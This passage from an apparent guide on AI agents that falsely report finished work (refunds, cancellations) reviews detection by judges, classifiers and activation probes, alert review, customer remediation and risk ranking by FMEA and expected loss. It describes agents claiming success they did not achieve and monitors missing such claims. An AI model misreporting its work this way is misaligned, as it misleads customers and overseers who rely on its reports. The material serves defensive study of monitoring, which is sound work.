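Advani attributes this to judges treating confident wording as evidence of completion. When GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5 and Llama judged failed runs, they rated those with confident closings as less likely to have failed than those that admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. An accurate judge would rate both groups as failures. The bias is plausible because in most text, a person who says a refund has gone through is telling the truth.

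Confident wording can't be the whole explanation. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64 and lowered DeepSeek-R1's. With the list of expected actions, Sonnet reached only 0.63. Advani concludes that the judges had the information and failed to use it. Some of that failure could still come from the wording, because he didn't test the list with the closing message removed.

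Advani also compared the methods as a company might use them, with people reviewing only the most suspicious runs. By flagging 10% of runs, the decision-tree classifier found 72% of the false successes (95% interval 63% to 80%), and the best judge found 13% (8% to 17%). These figures come from samples with very different shares of false successes. Half of the classifier's flags and 58% of the judge's were correct, which implies that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's sample and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge would find only 22% of the false successes in the judge's sample by flagging 10% of runs.

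The classifier still performs much better than the judge on equal terms. It found 72% of false successes while flagging about 5% of successful runs, whereas the judge found 13% while flagging about 8%. If 7% of runs were false successes, the judge would find roughly 16% of those false successes by flagging 10% of all runs.

The comparison favoured the classifiers in other ways. They had learned from thousands of labelled runs of the same benchmark, while the judges had no examples. When the classifiers were trained on airline runs and tested on retail, or the reverse, they scored 0.66 to 0.70, barely better than Sonnet's 0.64. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and none could query the database. Speed matters less than Advani suggests. A judge took about four seconds per run and the classifier about a millisecond, but a judge could check 10,000 runs one after another in about 11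 hours.

Judges in later tests have scored higher. Xu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the full run log and the files the agent had used or produced, and it reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84. The scores were higher partly because the cases were easier. Many failures left a visible tool error or irrelevant file, and the truthful runs included some in which the agent openly admitted failure. GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, reached 0.72 to 0.81 on the same runs, so a stronger judge can't account for most of the difference from Advani's results.

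Giving a judge access to evidence may help more than using a newer model. *AJ-Bench* (2026) compares ordinary judges with judges that can use tools and inspect the environment. The judges with tools scored an average of 0.13 higher on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that are correct. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes how they retrieve documents or inspect a workspace, then use the results to decide what to check next. Repeating Advani's test with a current model that can query the database would show whether it can exceed the 0.65 ceiling, and by how much.

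If a program can query the ledger, it can check a refund without a judge. Judges are more useful for claims that no program has been written to check, such as "I compared the hotels and booked the cheapest." *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists the mistakes to expect. Judges accept failed runs when the final screen looks right, when the agent did only part of the task, or when it ignored a condition such as "cheapest". They also reject successful runs in which the change isn't visible. Asking the judge a narrower question helps, as Smyth and colleagues did when they gave their judge the list of unopened files instead of the run log.

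### Claim-by-claim evidence records

A reviewer who receives a suspicious run still has to find the evidence for each claim, which may be one line among hundreds of steps. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a system that organises the run log around the claims. The system runs alongside an ordinary coding agent and copies every message, tool call and result without interpreting them.

A language model then groups these records into pieces of work, such as a command and its output, and those into phases, such as inspecting data or testing. It adds links showing which steps used, produced or checked a file, and which steps support a claim. A reviewer can start from a claim such as "all tests pass" and follow the links back to the test run and the exact code it tested.

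Kim and colleagues demonstrated this on two sessions with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. In one, the agent analysed air-quality measurements. Its first script crashed because a software package was missing, and the links led from the final report through the crash and the repair to the tables and the plot. In the other, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then noticed that the function did not handle missing nodes, so it added a check and tested that too. The final report mentions only one passing run, but the record shows which test covered which behaviour.

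These demonstrations show that the records are easier to navigate, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure detection rates or reviewers' performance, so they don't show whether reviewers catch more false reports. A model also infers the links, which can be incomplete or wrong. A mistaken link from a claim to a test would make a false report look well supported. The system therefore keeps the original records visible, and a reviewer should open them before accepting a claim.

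*Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes a lighter version, in which a model writes one short factual record of each run for several monitors to read later. The model is told to separate established facts from missing or uncertain ones and to give no verdict. For the airline, it could record that the agent requested a refund and that the log contains no payment confirmation.

### Readings of the model's internal activity

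A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, which may contain information missing from its output. Xu and colleagues' MCAIR system uses a probe, a small classifier trained on these numbers, to estimate during a run whether the final report will be false. The probe combines readings from the agent's first step, the two or three steps before the report, and the report itself.

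The probe was trained and tested on 3,210 runs by three small open-weight models, of which 940 (29%) ended in a false claim of completion. The impossible tasks came from Guo and colleagues' experiments with broken tools and missing documents, and GPT-5.5 wrote similar tasks that could be completed. On unseen tasks, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, while the best judge for each model reached 0.83 to 0.84.

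When the estimated risk exceeded 50%, the system prompted the agent to compare its progress or draft report with the evidence it had obtained. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a false claim of completion.

| Model | Instructions to the agent | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Don't give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Report limitations honestly | 37.7% | 14.0% |
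| Qwen3 8B | Don't give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Report limitations honestly | 33.1% | 9.8% |

The reductions are large, and they add to the effect of an honesty instruction. The detection scores need more caution. Every false claim in the data came from a task that could not be completed, so the probe could score well partly by recognising such tasks. The AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.05 without the reading from the first step, which suggests that this happened. The agent had not yet called any tool at that step, so the reading could only reflect the request. Researchers could test for this by giving the agent identical requests with working and broken tools.

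Naagarajan and Streif used internal activity without any labelled failures. They recorded an average successful run and measured how far each step of a new run departed from it:

$$z_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left\lVert\frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert_2$$

$h_t$ is the list of $d$ numbers read just before step $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations of those numbers over successful runs. A run's score is its highest $z_t$. On 660 customer-service runs, this score reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for counting the steps and 0.43 for an LLM judge that called 99% of the runs failures. However, many of the failed runs ended with the agent openly handing the customer to a human. In a pooled set that excluded failures that had raised a tool error, the AUROC fell to 0.62 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.72).

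Only someone who runs the model can take these readings. An airline that rents a commercial model over the internet can't use either method unless the developer offers it as a service.

### How many alerts people can review

A monitor that performs well in a test can produce mostly false alarms in live use, because false reports are rarer there. If $p$ is the share of runs that are false successes, $r$ the share of them that the monitor flags, and $f$ the share of other runs that it flags by mistake, then the share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

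$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,f}$$

Advani's classifier found 72% of false successes ($r$) with 50% precision when they made up about 7% of runs, so $f$ was about 5.4%. The table shows the results of applying these rates to 10,000 runs if a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged run.

| False successes among 10,000 runs | Found | False alarms | Precision | Review time | Time per false success found |
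|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 694 (7%) | 500 | 500 | 50% | 83 hours | 10 minutes |
| 200 (2%) | 144 | 527 | 21% | 56 hours | 23 minutes |
| 100 (1%) | 72 | 532 | 12% | 50 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10 (0.1%) | 7 | 537 | 1% | 45 hours | over 6 hours |

If 1% of runs are false successes, seven of every eight flags are false alarms. The classifier is still useful, because 50 hours of review would find 72 false successes among flagged runs and only about six among randomly chosen ones. At 0.1%, few companies would pay for the review, and reviewers who see one real case in 75 flags may start to dismiss flags without reading them. Naagarajan and Streif report a similar decline for their monitor, whose precision falls from 25% when 5% of runs fail to 6% when 1% fail. They recommend using it to rank runs for human review.

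A company can reduce reviewers' work by having a program check each flagged run against the available records and send them only the runs it can't settle. Reviewers should also see some runs that the monitor did not flag. Otherwise nobody will learn about the 28 in 100 false successes that the monitor misses, or notice when a new model's wording makes the monitor miss more.

### After a confirmed case

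Once a reviewer has confirmed that the airline never sent a customer her $686, someone has to tell her, repair the records and look for other customers with the same problem. If she can still dispute the charge with her bank, the airline should tell her at once, even before it sends the money. Otherwise it can pay first and contact her the same day. The airline should explain that the earlier report was wrong, what it has now done, and when the money should arrive. It should also ask whether she lost anything by relying on the report, such as through an overdraft fee.

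Before sending the money again, a clerk should look up the refund's unique reference in case the payment is only late. After sending it, the clerk should confirm the new entry in the ledger. The case record also needs correcting because it still shows "refund issued" with the wrong date.

How to search for other cases depends on what caused the first one. If the queue confirmed a refund and then dropped it, the airline should list every confirmation without a matching payment since the fault began. At 20 dropped refunds a month, after three months 60 customers have not received their refunds, and the agent has misled 54 of them. The airline owes money to all 60, including the six whom the agent did not mislead. If no tool failed and the agent never sent the request, the airline should look for runs in which the agent reported a refund but the logs contain no refund request. Searching for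 the exact sentence that the agent wrote would miss cases that it worded differently.

Before anyone changes the agent, the airline should save the run log, the tools' responses and the versions of the model and its instructions. Testers can then reproduce the case and rerun it after every update. Naagarajan and Streif add that the alerts belong in the audit trail, because someone could use a cheap monitor to find failed runs and quietly discard them. The airline should therefore also record when anyone deletes or filters alerts.

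## Ranking the scenarios and choosing what to fix first

Read-back checks, ledger comparisons and human reviewers all cost money, so a company with a dozen scenarios has to decide which to address first. It can place them on a grid of likelihood and impact, score each one by multiplying three ratings, or estimate the expected loss from each in money. These methods can rank the same scenarios differently.

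An invented insurer has an agent that each month handles 20,000 small refunds, 10,000 address changes and 500 cancellations of annual business policies. The agent falsely reports success on 2% of the refunds, 3% of the address changes and 1% of the cancellations. A customer who believes a false refund report loses $40 on average, because most customers get their money eventually. A wrong address costs $15 in repeated letters. A false report of a cancellation costs $5,000, because the policy renews and the customer owes another year's premium.

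### The likelihood-impact grid

A likelihood-impact grid, or risk matrix, sorts likelihood and impact into a few bands and gives each combination a priority. Suppose the insurer numbers its likelihood bands 1 (up to 1% of requests), 2 (up to 5%) and 3 (more than 5%). Its impact bands are 1 (up to $100 a case), 2 (up to $1,000) and 3 (more than $1,000), and it multiplies the two band numbers to get the priority.

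Cancellations score 3. Refunds and address changes both score 2, although there are twice as many refund requests as address-change requests and each false report of a refund costs more. Suppose we add a scenario in which the agent falsely reports attaching a photo to an insurance claim, and that this happens in 2% of requests to attach one and costs $150 each time. This scenario scores 4 and goes to the top of the list, but its average loss is $3 per request, compared with $50 for a cancellation.

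Such reversals are a general weakness of grids. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that grids can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one, and that typical grids may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, in which a grid from a US military standard ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order. Cox also found that a grid can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. False reports may well follow that pattern, since companies tend to guard most closely the actions that could do the most harm.

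*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) criticises grids but notes that their users often defend them as the only option when numbers are lacking. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that grids keep a workshop on track and prompt discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends grids for quickly showing senior managers the most significant issues without masses of detail on minor ones.

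These are good reasons to use a grid for a first sort, when a team has to get through 30 scenarios in an afternoon. Missing numbers are a weaker reason, because placing a failure in the band "up to 1%" already requires a judgement about its rate. An assessor who can make that judgement can also write down a range, such as 0.5% to 2%, and use both ends in a calculation.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

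Engineers developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find weaknesses in a product or process before they cause harm. A team from several disciplines draws a flowchart of the process and lists what could fail at each step, with causes and effects. As *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* describes, the team then rates each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number. A high detectability rating means the failure is hard to catch.

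FMEA suits false reports better than a two-sided grid because it includes a detection rating, which a false report worsens even if nothing else changes. Suppose the team rates a failed refund that the agent admits at 4 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 2 for detection, for a score of 40. If the agent reports success instead, the detection rating might rise to 9 and the score to 180, even though the payment system is no less reliable.

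The team must avoid counting this effect twice, as with late discovery on the four-step harm scale. It can do this by rating severity as the harm if nobody catches the failure in time, and detection as the difficulty of catching it in time.

Multiplying the ratings causes a larger problem. Consider two more invented failures:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
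| The agent falsely reports that it has backed up a disk before somebody wipes it | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| The agent falsely reports that it has changed a newsletter preference | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

The backup and newsletter failures both score 90, but their risks may differ because the ratings give only an order. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad. Suppose the backup failure's severity of 9 stands for a loss of $50,000 and its occurrence of 2 means one task in 10,000, while the newsletter failure's severity of 3 stands for $50 and its occurrence of 6 means one task in 100. The backup failure then costs $5 per task on average and the newsletter failure 50 cents. If severity 9 stood for only $1,000, the backup failure would cost 10 cents per task and rank below the newsletter failure.

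Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, counted such ties and found that multiplying three ratings from 1 to 10 gives only 120 different scores for 1,000 combinations, with as many as 24 combinations sharing one score. In car manufacturing, a dangerous fault that testers have a moderately high chance of catching can score 360, the same as a fault in the car's finish that they can't catch at all. Using fewer rating levels doesn't help, because the problem comes from multiplying ranks.

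A small change of opinion can also affect some scores much more than others, as *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) points out. Raising the detection rating by one point adds 81 to the score if severity and occurrence are both 9, but only 4 if both are 2.

Wheeler instead suggests writing the ratings side by side, with severity first, and sorting the codes. On a five-level scale, the backup failure might be 513 and the newsletter failure 233, so the backup failure comes first. This preserves the order of the ratings, but severity outweighs the other two ratings. A severe failure that is very rare and easy to catch (511) outranks a slightly milder one that is common and almost impossible to catch (455). A reader of Wheeler's column raised much the same objection.

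The car industry has made a similar change. Its older method already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number, according to Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Major Advance* (2020). In 2019, the North American industry group AIAG and its German counterpart, VDA, replaced that number with tables of "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). These tables give most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

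FMEA is still useful for finding failures that a team has overlooked. Wheeler never uses it, but he grants that it is better than doing nothing before production starts, when there are no data. Another of his readers suggested replacing the severity rating with a cost in dollars and the other two ratings with probabilities. It is then legitimate to multiply the three numbers, and their product is an expected loss.

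### Expected loss

For false reports, the calculation is

$$\text{monthly loss}=N\times b\times u\times c$$

where $N$ is the number of requests a month and $b$ is the base rate found by auditing finished tasks. The probability of uncaught reliance, $u$, is the chance that a misled user relies on the report and nobody else catches the error in time. The cost per case, $c$, is the average harm beyond that of an honest failure.

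For the invented insurer, with invented reliance figures, the results are:

| Task | Requests a month | Base rate | Uncaught reliance | Cost per case | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance cancellations | 500 | 1% | 0.9 | $5,000 | $22,500 |
| Refunds | 20,000 | 2% | 0.6 | $40 | $9,600 |
| Address changes | 10,000 | 3% | 0.5 | $15 | $2,250 |

Cancellations rank first because they cause about two-thirds of the total loss, even though they produce only five false reports a month, compared with 400 for refunds and 300 for address changes. Ranking the scenarios by base rate would put them in exactly the wrong order. Ranking by the number of complaints would probably also put cancellations last, since four or five complaints a month are easy to miss among hundreds.

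Because the formula multiplies its inputs, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same factor. If the real cost per case is half the estimate, the real loss is also half the estimated loss.

### Halving and doubling the base rates

None of these base rates is certain. A sensitivity analysis shows whether the ranking would survive plausible errors, by changing the inputs and recalculating.

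| Task | Base rate halved | As estimated | Base rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance cancellations | $11,250 | $22,500 | $45,000 |
| Refunds | $4,800 | $9,600 | $19,200 |
| Address changes | $1,125 | $2,250 | $4,500 |

Address changes rank last in every case. Even if their base rate is doubled and the base rate for refunds is halved, they cost $4,500, compared with $4,800 for refunds. The insurer can therefore leave address changes for later without measuring them again.

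Cancellations still rank above refunds if only one of the two base rates is wrong by a factor of two. Refunds rank above cancellations if the cancellation rate is half the estimate and the refund rate is double, since refunds then cost $19,200 and cancellations $11,250. With the other inputs fixed, refunds also rank above cancellations if the refund rate is above about 4.7% or the cancellation rate is below about 0.43%.

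The rate of false cancellation reports is the number to measure next. Suppose the insurer's 1% came from an audit of 300 cancellations that found three false reports. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to 2.9%, or a monthly loss of $7,700 to $65,000. The lower end is below the estimate for refunds. A program could compare all 6,000 of last year's cancellation reports with the policy records. If it found 60 false reports, the interval would narrow to 0.8% to 1.3%, or $17,500 to $28,900 a month.

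The cost per case is worth checking at the same time. If the insurer usually reverses the renewal when a customer complains, the average loss could be far below $5,000, and refunds would rank first if that loss were below about $2,130. Reading a dozen old complaints would show whether the loss is likely to be that low. The reliance figures matter less because they are probabilities and can't exceed 1. Even if every misled refund customer relied on the report, refunds would cost $16,000.

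More measurement is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. A cheap control can go in straight away if it would save at least as much as it costs, even with the risk at the low end of its estimated range.

### Loss avoided per dollar

The largest loss isn't necessarily the best one to spend money on, because it may be expensive to prevent. Cox similarly criticizes grids because their categories can't show how to divide a budget. You can't tell from a cell marked "high" how much of the risk a given control would remove.

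Expressing losses in dollars lets the insurer compare controls directly. A read-back check on cancellations might catch 90% of the false reports and avoid $20,250 of the $22,500 monthly loss. The costs and effects below are also invented.

| Control | Effect | Loss avoided a month | Cost a month | Avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back check on cancellations | Stops 90% of false reports | $20,250 | $3,000 | $6.75 |
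| Email from the policy system when a cancellation takes effect | Lowers uncaught reliance from 0.9 to 0.5 | $10,000 | $500 | $20.00 |
| Read-back check on refunds | Stops 90% of false reports | $8,640 | $2,400 | $3.60 |
| Read-back check on address changes | Stops 90% of false reports | $2,025 | $1,500 | $1.35 |

The email doesn't change the failure rate, so the agent still makes five false reports a month. It works because the agent tells customers to expect an email from the policy system by a certain date, and some who don't receive it will call before the policy renews. If the email is late for 5% of the 495 genuine cancellations, about 25 customers will also call needlessly, and the cost of those calls should be included in the table.

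Buying controls in order of loss avoided per dollar can avoid less loss than another choice within the same budget, because a control can't be bought in part. With $3,000 a month to spend, the insurer might buy the email first and then be able to afford only the refund check. Those two would avoid $18,640 in losses, while spending the whole budget on the cancellation check would avoid $20,250.

Controls on the same scenario also overlap, so their savings can't simply be added together. The check alone leaves a loss of $2,250. Adding the email lowers that loss by $1,000, not the $10,000 it would save on its own. The email is still worth adding at $500 a month. If it cost $1,500, it would look nearly as good as the check in the table, but adding it to the check would lose money.

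The calculation assumes that the check and the email fail independently. If both read the same policy record, and that record changes to "cancelled" before the cancellation takes effect, the check will pass and the customer will receive her email. The 90% is a share of false reports, not dollars. If the missed 10% concern large policies held with a partner company, whose records the insurer's software can't query, the check will avoid less than $20,250.

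Each new control changes the ranking. Once the check on cancellations is running, refunds become the largest loss, so the insurer should compare the remaining controls again.

### Where expected loss fails

An average is a poor guide to a loss that the company or the customer could not survive. Suppose that once in 50 years, the agent falsely reports that it has copied the insurer's policy archive, somebody deletes the original, and the loss is $3 million. That averages $5,000 a month, about half the figure for refunds. The 50-year estimate is also mostly guesswork, because no affordable audit could confirm it. If the harm is to somebody's health, there may be no agreed way to put a dollar value on it.

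For such harm the company needs a rule that doesn't depend on the estimate. If nobody could undo the harm, the company should not let the agent take the action until a program can check its effect in a record the agent can't write to. The agent may still prepare the action. In the archive example, it can start the copy, but a separate program compares the copy with the original file by file before allowing the deletion. When no such check exists, a delay can make the harm repairable. Keeping the original for 60 days gives somebody time to open the copy and notice what is missing.

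Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In the slides *Agentic Security* (January 2026), Sotiropoulos, who co-leads a project on agent security, recommends human approval for each action but also gives an example in which it fails. An assistant claims that a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified", and a finance operator approves the payment, which is fraudulent. An approver who sees only the agent's summary is relying on the report that needs checking, so the approval screen should show the underlying record.

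Making an agent read-only prevents some false reports but not others. In *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, Velida describes his own health assistant, whose 12 tools can only read data. It has no tool for deleting records, so it can't try to delete one, fail, and report success. But if a query fails, it could still make up a plausible number, and he worries that a user might change the timing of her medication because of it.

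Like the harm grades, the cost per case should be based on the customer's loss, not the company's. When the insurer fails to cancel a policy, it collects another $5,000 premium and records it as income. The calculation should leave out that gain, because subtracting it from the customer's loss would bring the total to zero. The company can make the customer's loss harder to forget by repaying every affected customer it finds and charging the repayments to the team that runs the agent.

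An average can also hide a severe loss to a few people. An average loss of $40 per refund could mean that every misled customer loses $40, or that one in 100 loses $4,000 and the others lose nothing. The risk register should list the worst plausible loss to one person beside the average. If the person couldn't recover from that loss, the rule for irreversible harm applies, however small the average is.

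Finally, the formula gives the same result whether failures arrive steadily or all at once. The insurer's 400 false refund reports a month could arrive at a steady 13 a day. Or a payment fault could make every refund report false for one week a year, producing about 4,670 false reports, an average of 389 a month. The annual loss is nearly the same, but the bad week costs about $112,000 at once. It would probably cost more, because staff couldn't handle so many cases before deadlines passed.

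One cause can also affect several rows of the register. If refunds, address changes and cancellations all use the same message queue, a fault in the queue will raise all three base rates at once. A new model version could do the same. The assessor should therefore give each shared component its own entry and estimate the loss if everything that depends on it failed together.

The remedy is to limit how far a fault can spread before somebody notices it. Sotiropoulos recommends limiting how fast agents can act and separating them from one another. The insurer could compare refund reports with the payment ledger every day and stop the agent from handling refunds if more than 30 were false. Independent failures averaging 13 a day would almost never exceed 30 by chance, so a higher count would point to a common cause.

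### NIST and OWASP

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework covers AI systems of every kind, so it contains no specific procedure for false reports of completed work. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Several of its recommendations apply to ranking. Under "map", organisations should document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, using past use, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the development team. Under "measure", they should record any risk they can't or won't measure. Under "manage", they should set priorities by impact, likelihood and available resources, then decide whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each risk. They should also document the risk that remains for buyers and users.

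An expected-loss table supplies much of this documentation, but the framework doesn't require one, and a company could use a grid instead. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. But it advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely when the risk is unacceptable, for instance when severe harm is already occurring, until they can manage the risk. This advice supports withholding an action from the agent even if the action's average loss is low.

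OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, addressed agents more directly in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It released the list in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers, companies and other contributors. The entry closest to false reports is number nine, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", which the launch post describes as confident, polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions (OWASP, 2025). Entry eight, "Cascading Failures", covers false signals that spread through automated systems, as when one agent closes a complaint because another has falsely reported a refund.

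OWASP wrote the list for security teams, and most of Sotiropoulos's examples involve an attacker. In the supplier case, someone had planted false information in the assistant's memory. But an agent can report a refund it never made without an attacker's involvement, so a company that looks only for attacks would miss this failure. Velida argues that unintentional over-trust is the bigger risk for an agent like his.

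He quotes OWASP's guidelines for entry nine, several of which suit false reports well. Under these, companies should require approval in several steps before risky actions and keep tamper-proof records of what the agent did. They should show cues such as "low certainty" or "unverified source" beside high-impact actions. Users should get a plain-language risk summary that the model did not write, and a way to flag suspicious behaviour that triggers a review or a temporary lockdown. A customer who flags a missing refund can start the search for other victims, but she will only do so once she stops believing the agent's report.

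OWASP's list is useful for finding missing scenarios and as a common vocabulary. Its numbering shouldn't decide a company's order of work, because the list covers agents in general, whereas the insurer's ranking depends on its own volumes and costs. OWASP (2026) has since updated its separate list for language-model applications and extended the cross-references to NIST's guidance and the agentic list, which helps a company that has to report the same risk under several frameworks.

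### When to assess again

Every input in the formula can change after the assessment. Sotiropoulos warns against treating assurance as "one and done", and the Ministry of Defence suggests using a grid during a system's service life to judge concerns raised by incidents or proposed design changes. For an agent, the kind of change determines which inputs need to be measured again.

| Change | What to measure again |
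|---|---|
| New model, or new instructions to the agent | Base rates, by repeating the fault tests and saved failure cases before release |
| New tool, or a new message from an old one | The base rate for tasks that use it, and whether the read-back query still proves the effect |
| New users, such as the public instead of staff | Uncaught reliance and cost per case |
| Longer tasks, or more requests | Request volume and base rates |
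| Changed deadlines or refund rules | Cost per case |
| A confirmed false report from an unknown cause | The whole scenario, and any others that share the cause |

A new model can have the same average rate of false reports as the old one and still reverse the ranking, for example by falsely reporting fewer refunds and more cancellations. The insurer should therefore test each costly action separately. It can also release the new model to a small share of customers first, which limits the damage if false reports become more common for every action.

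New users are easy to overlook because the software hasn't changed. Suppose the insurer's own staff used the agent for cancellations and routinely checked the policy record afterwards. If the insurer then opens the agent to customers, who can't see that record, uncaught reliance might rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The monthly loss would then rise from $2,500 to $22,500, even though the agent made the same number of errors.

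A supplier may update a rented model or alter a tool's response without announcing it, so the company also needs to repeat a few tests on a fixed schedule. It can take sensible alarm levels for these tests from the sensitivity analysis. For example, the insurer can note in its register that refunds overtake cancellations in the ranking at a base rate of 4.7%, and review its order of work if an audit finds a rate close to that.
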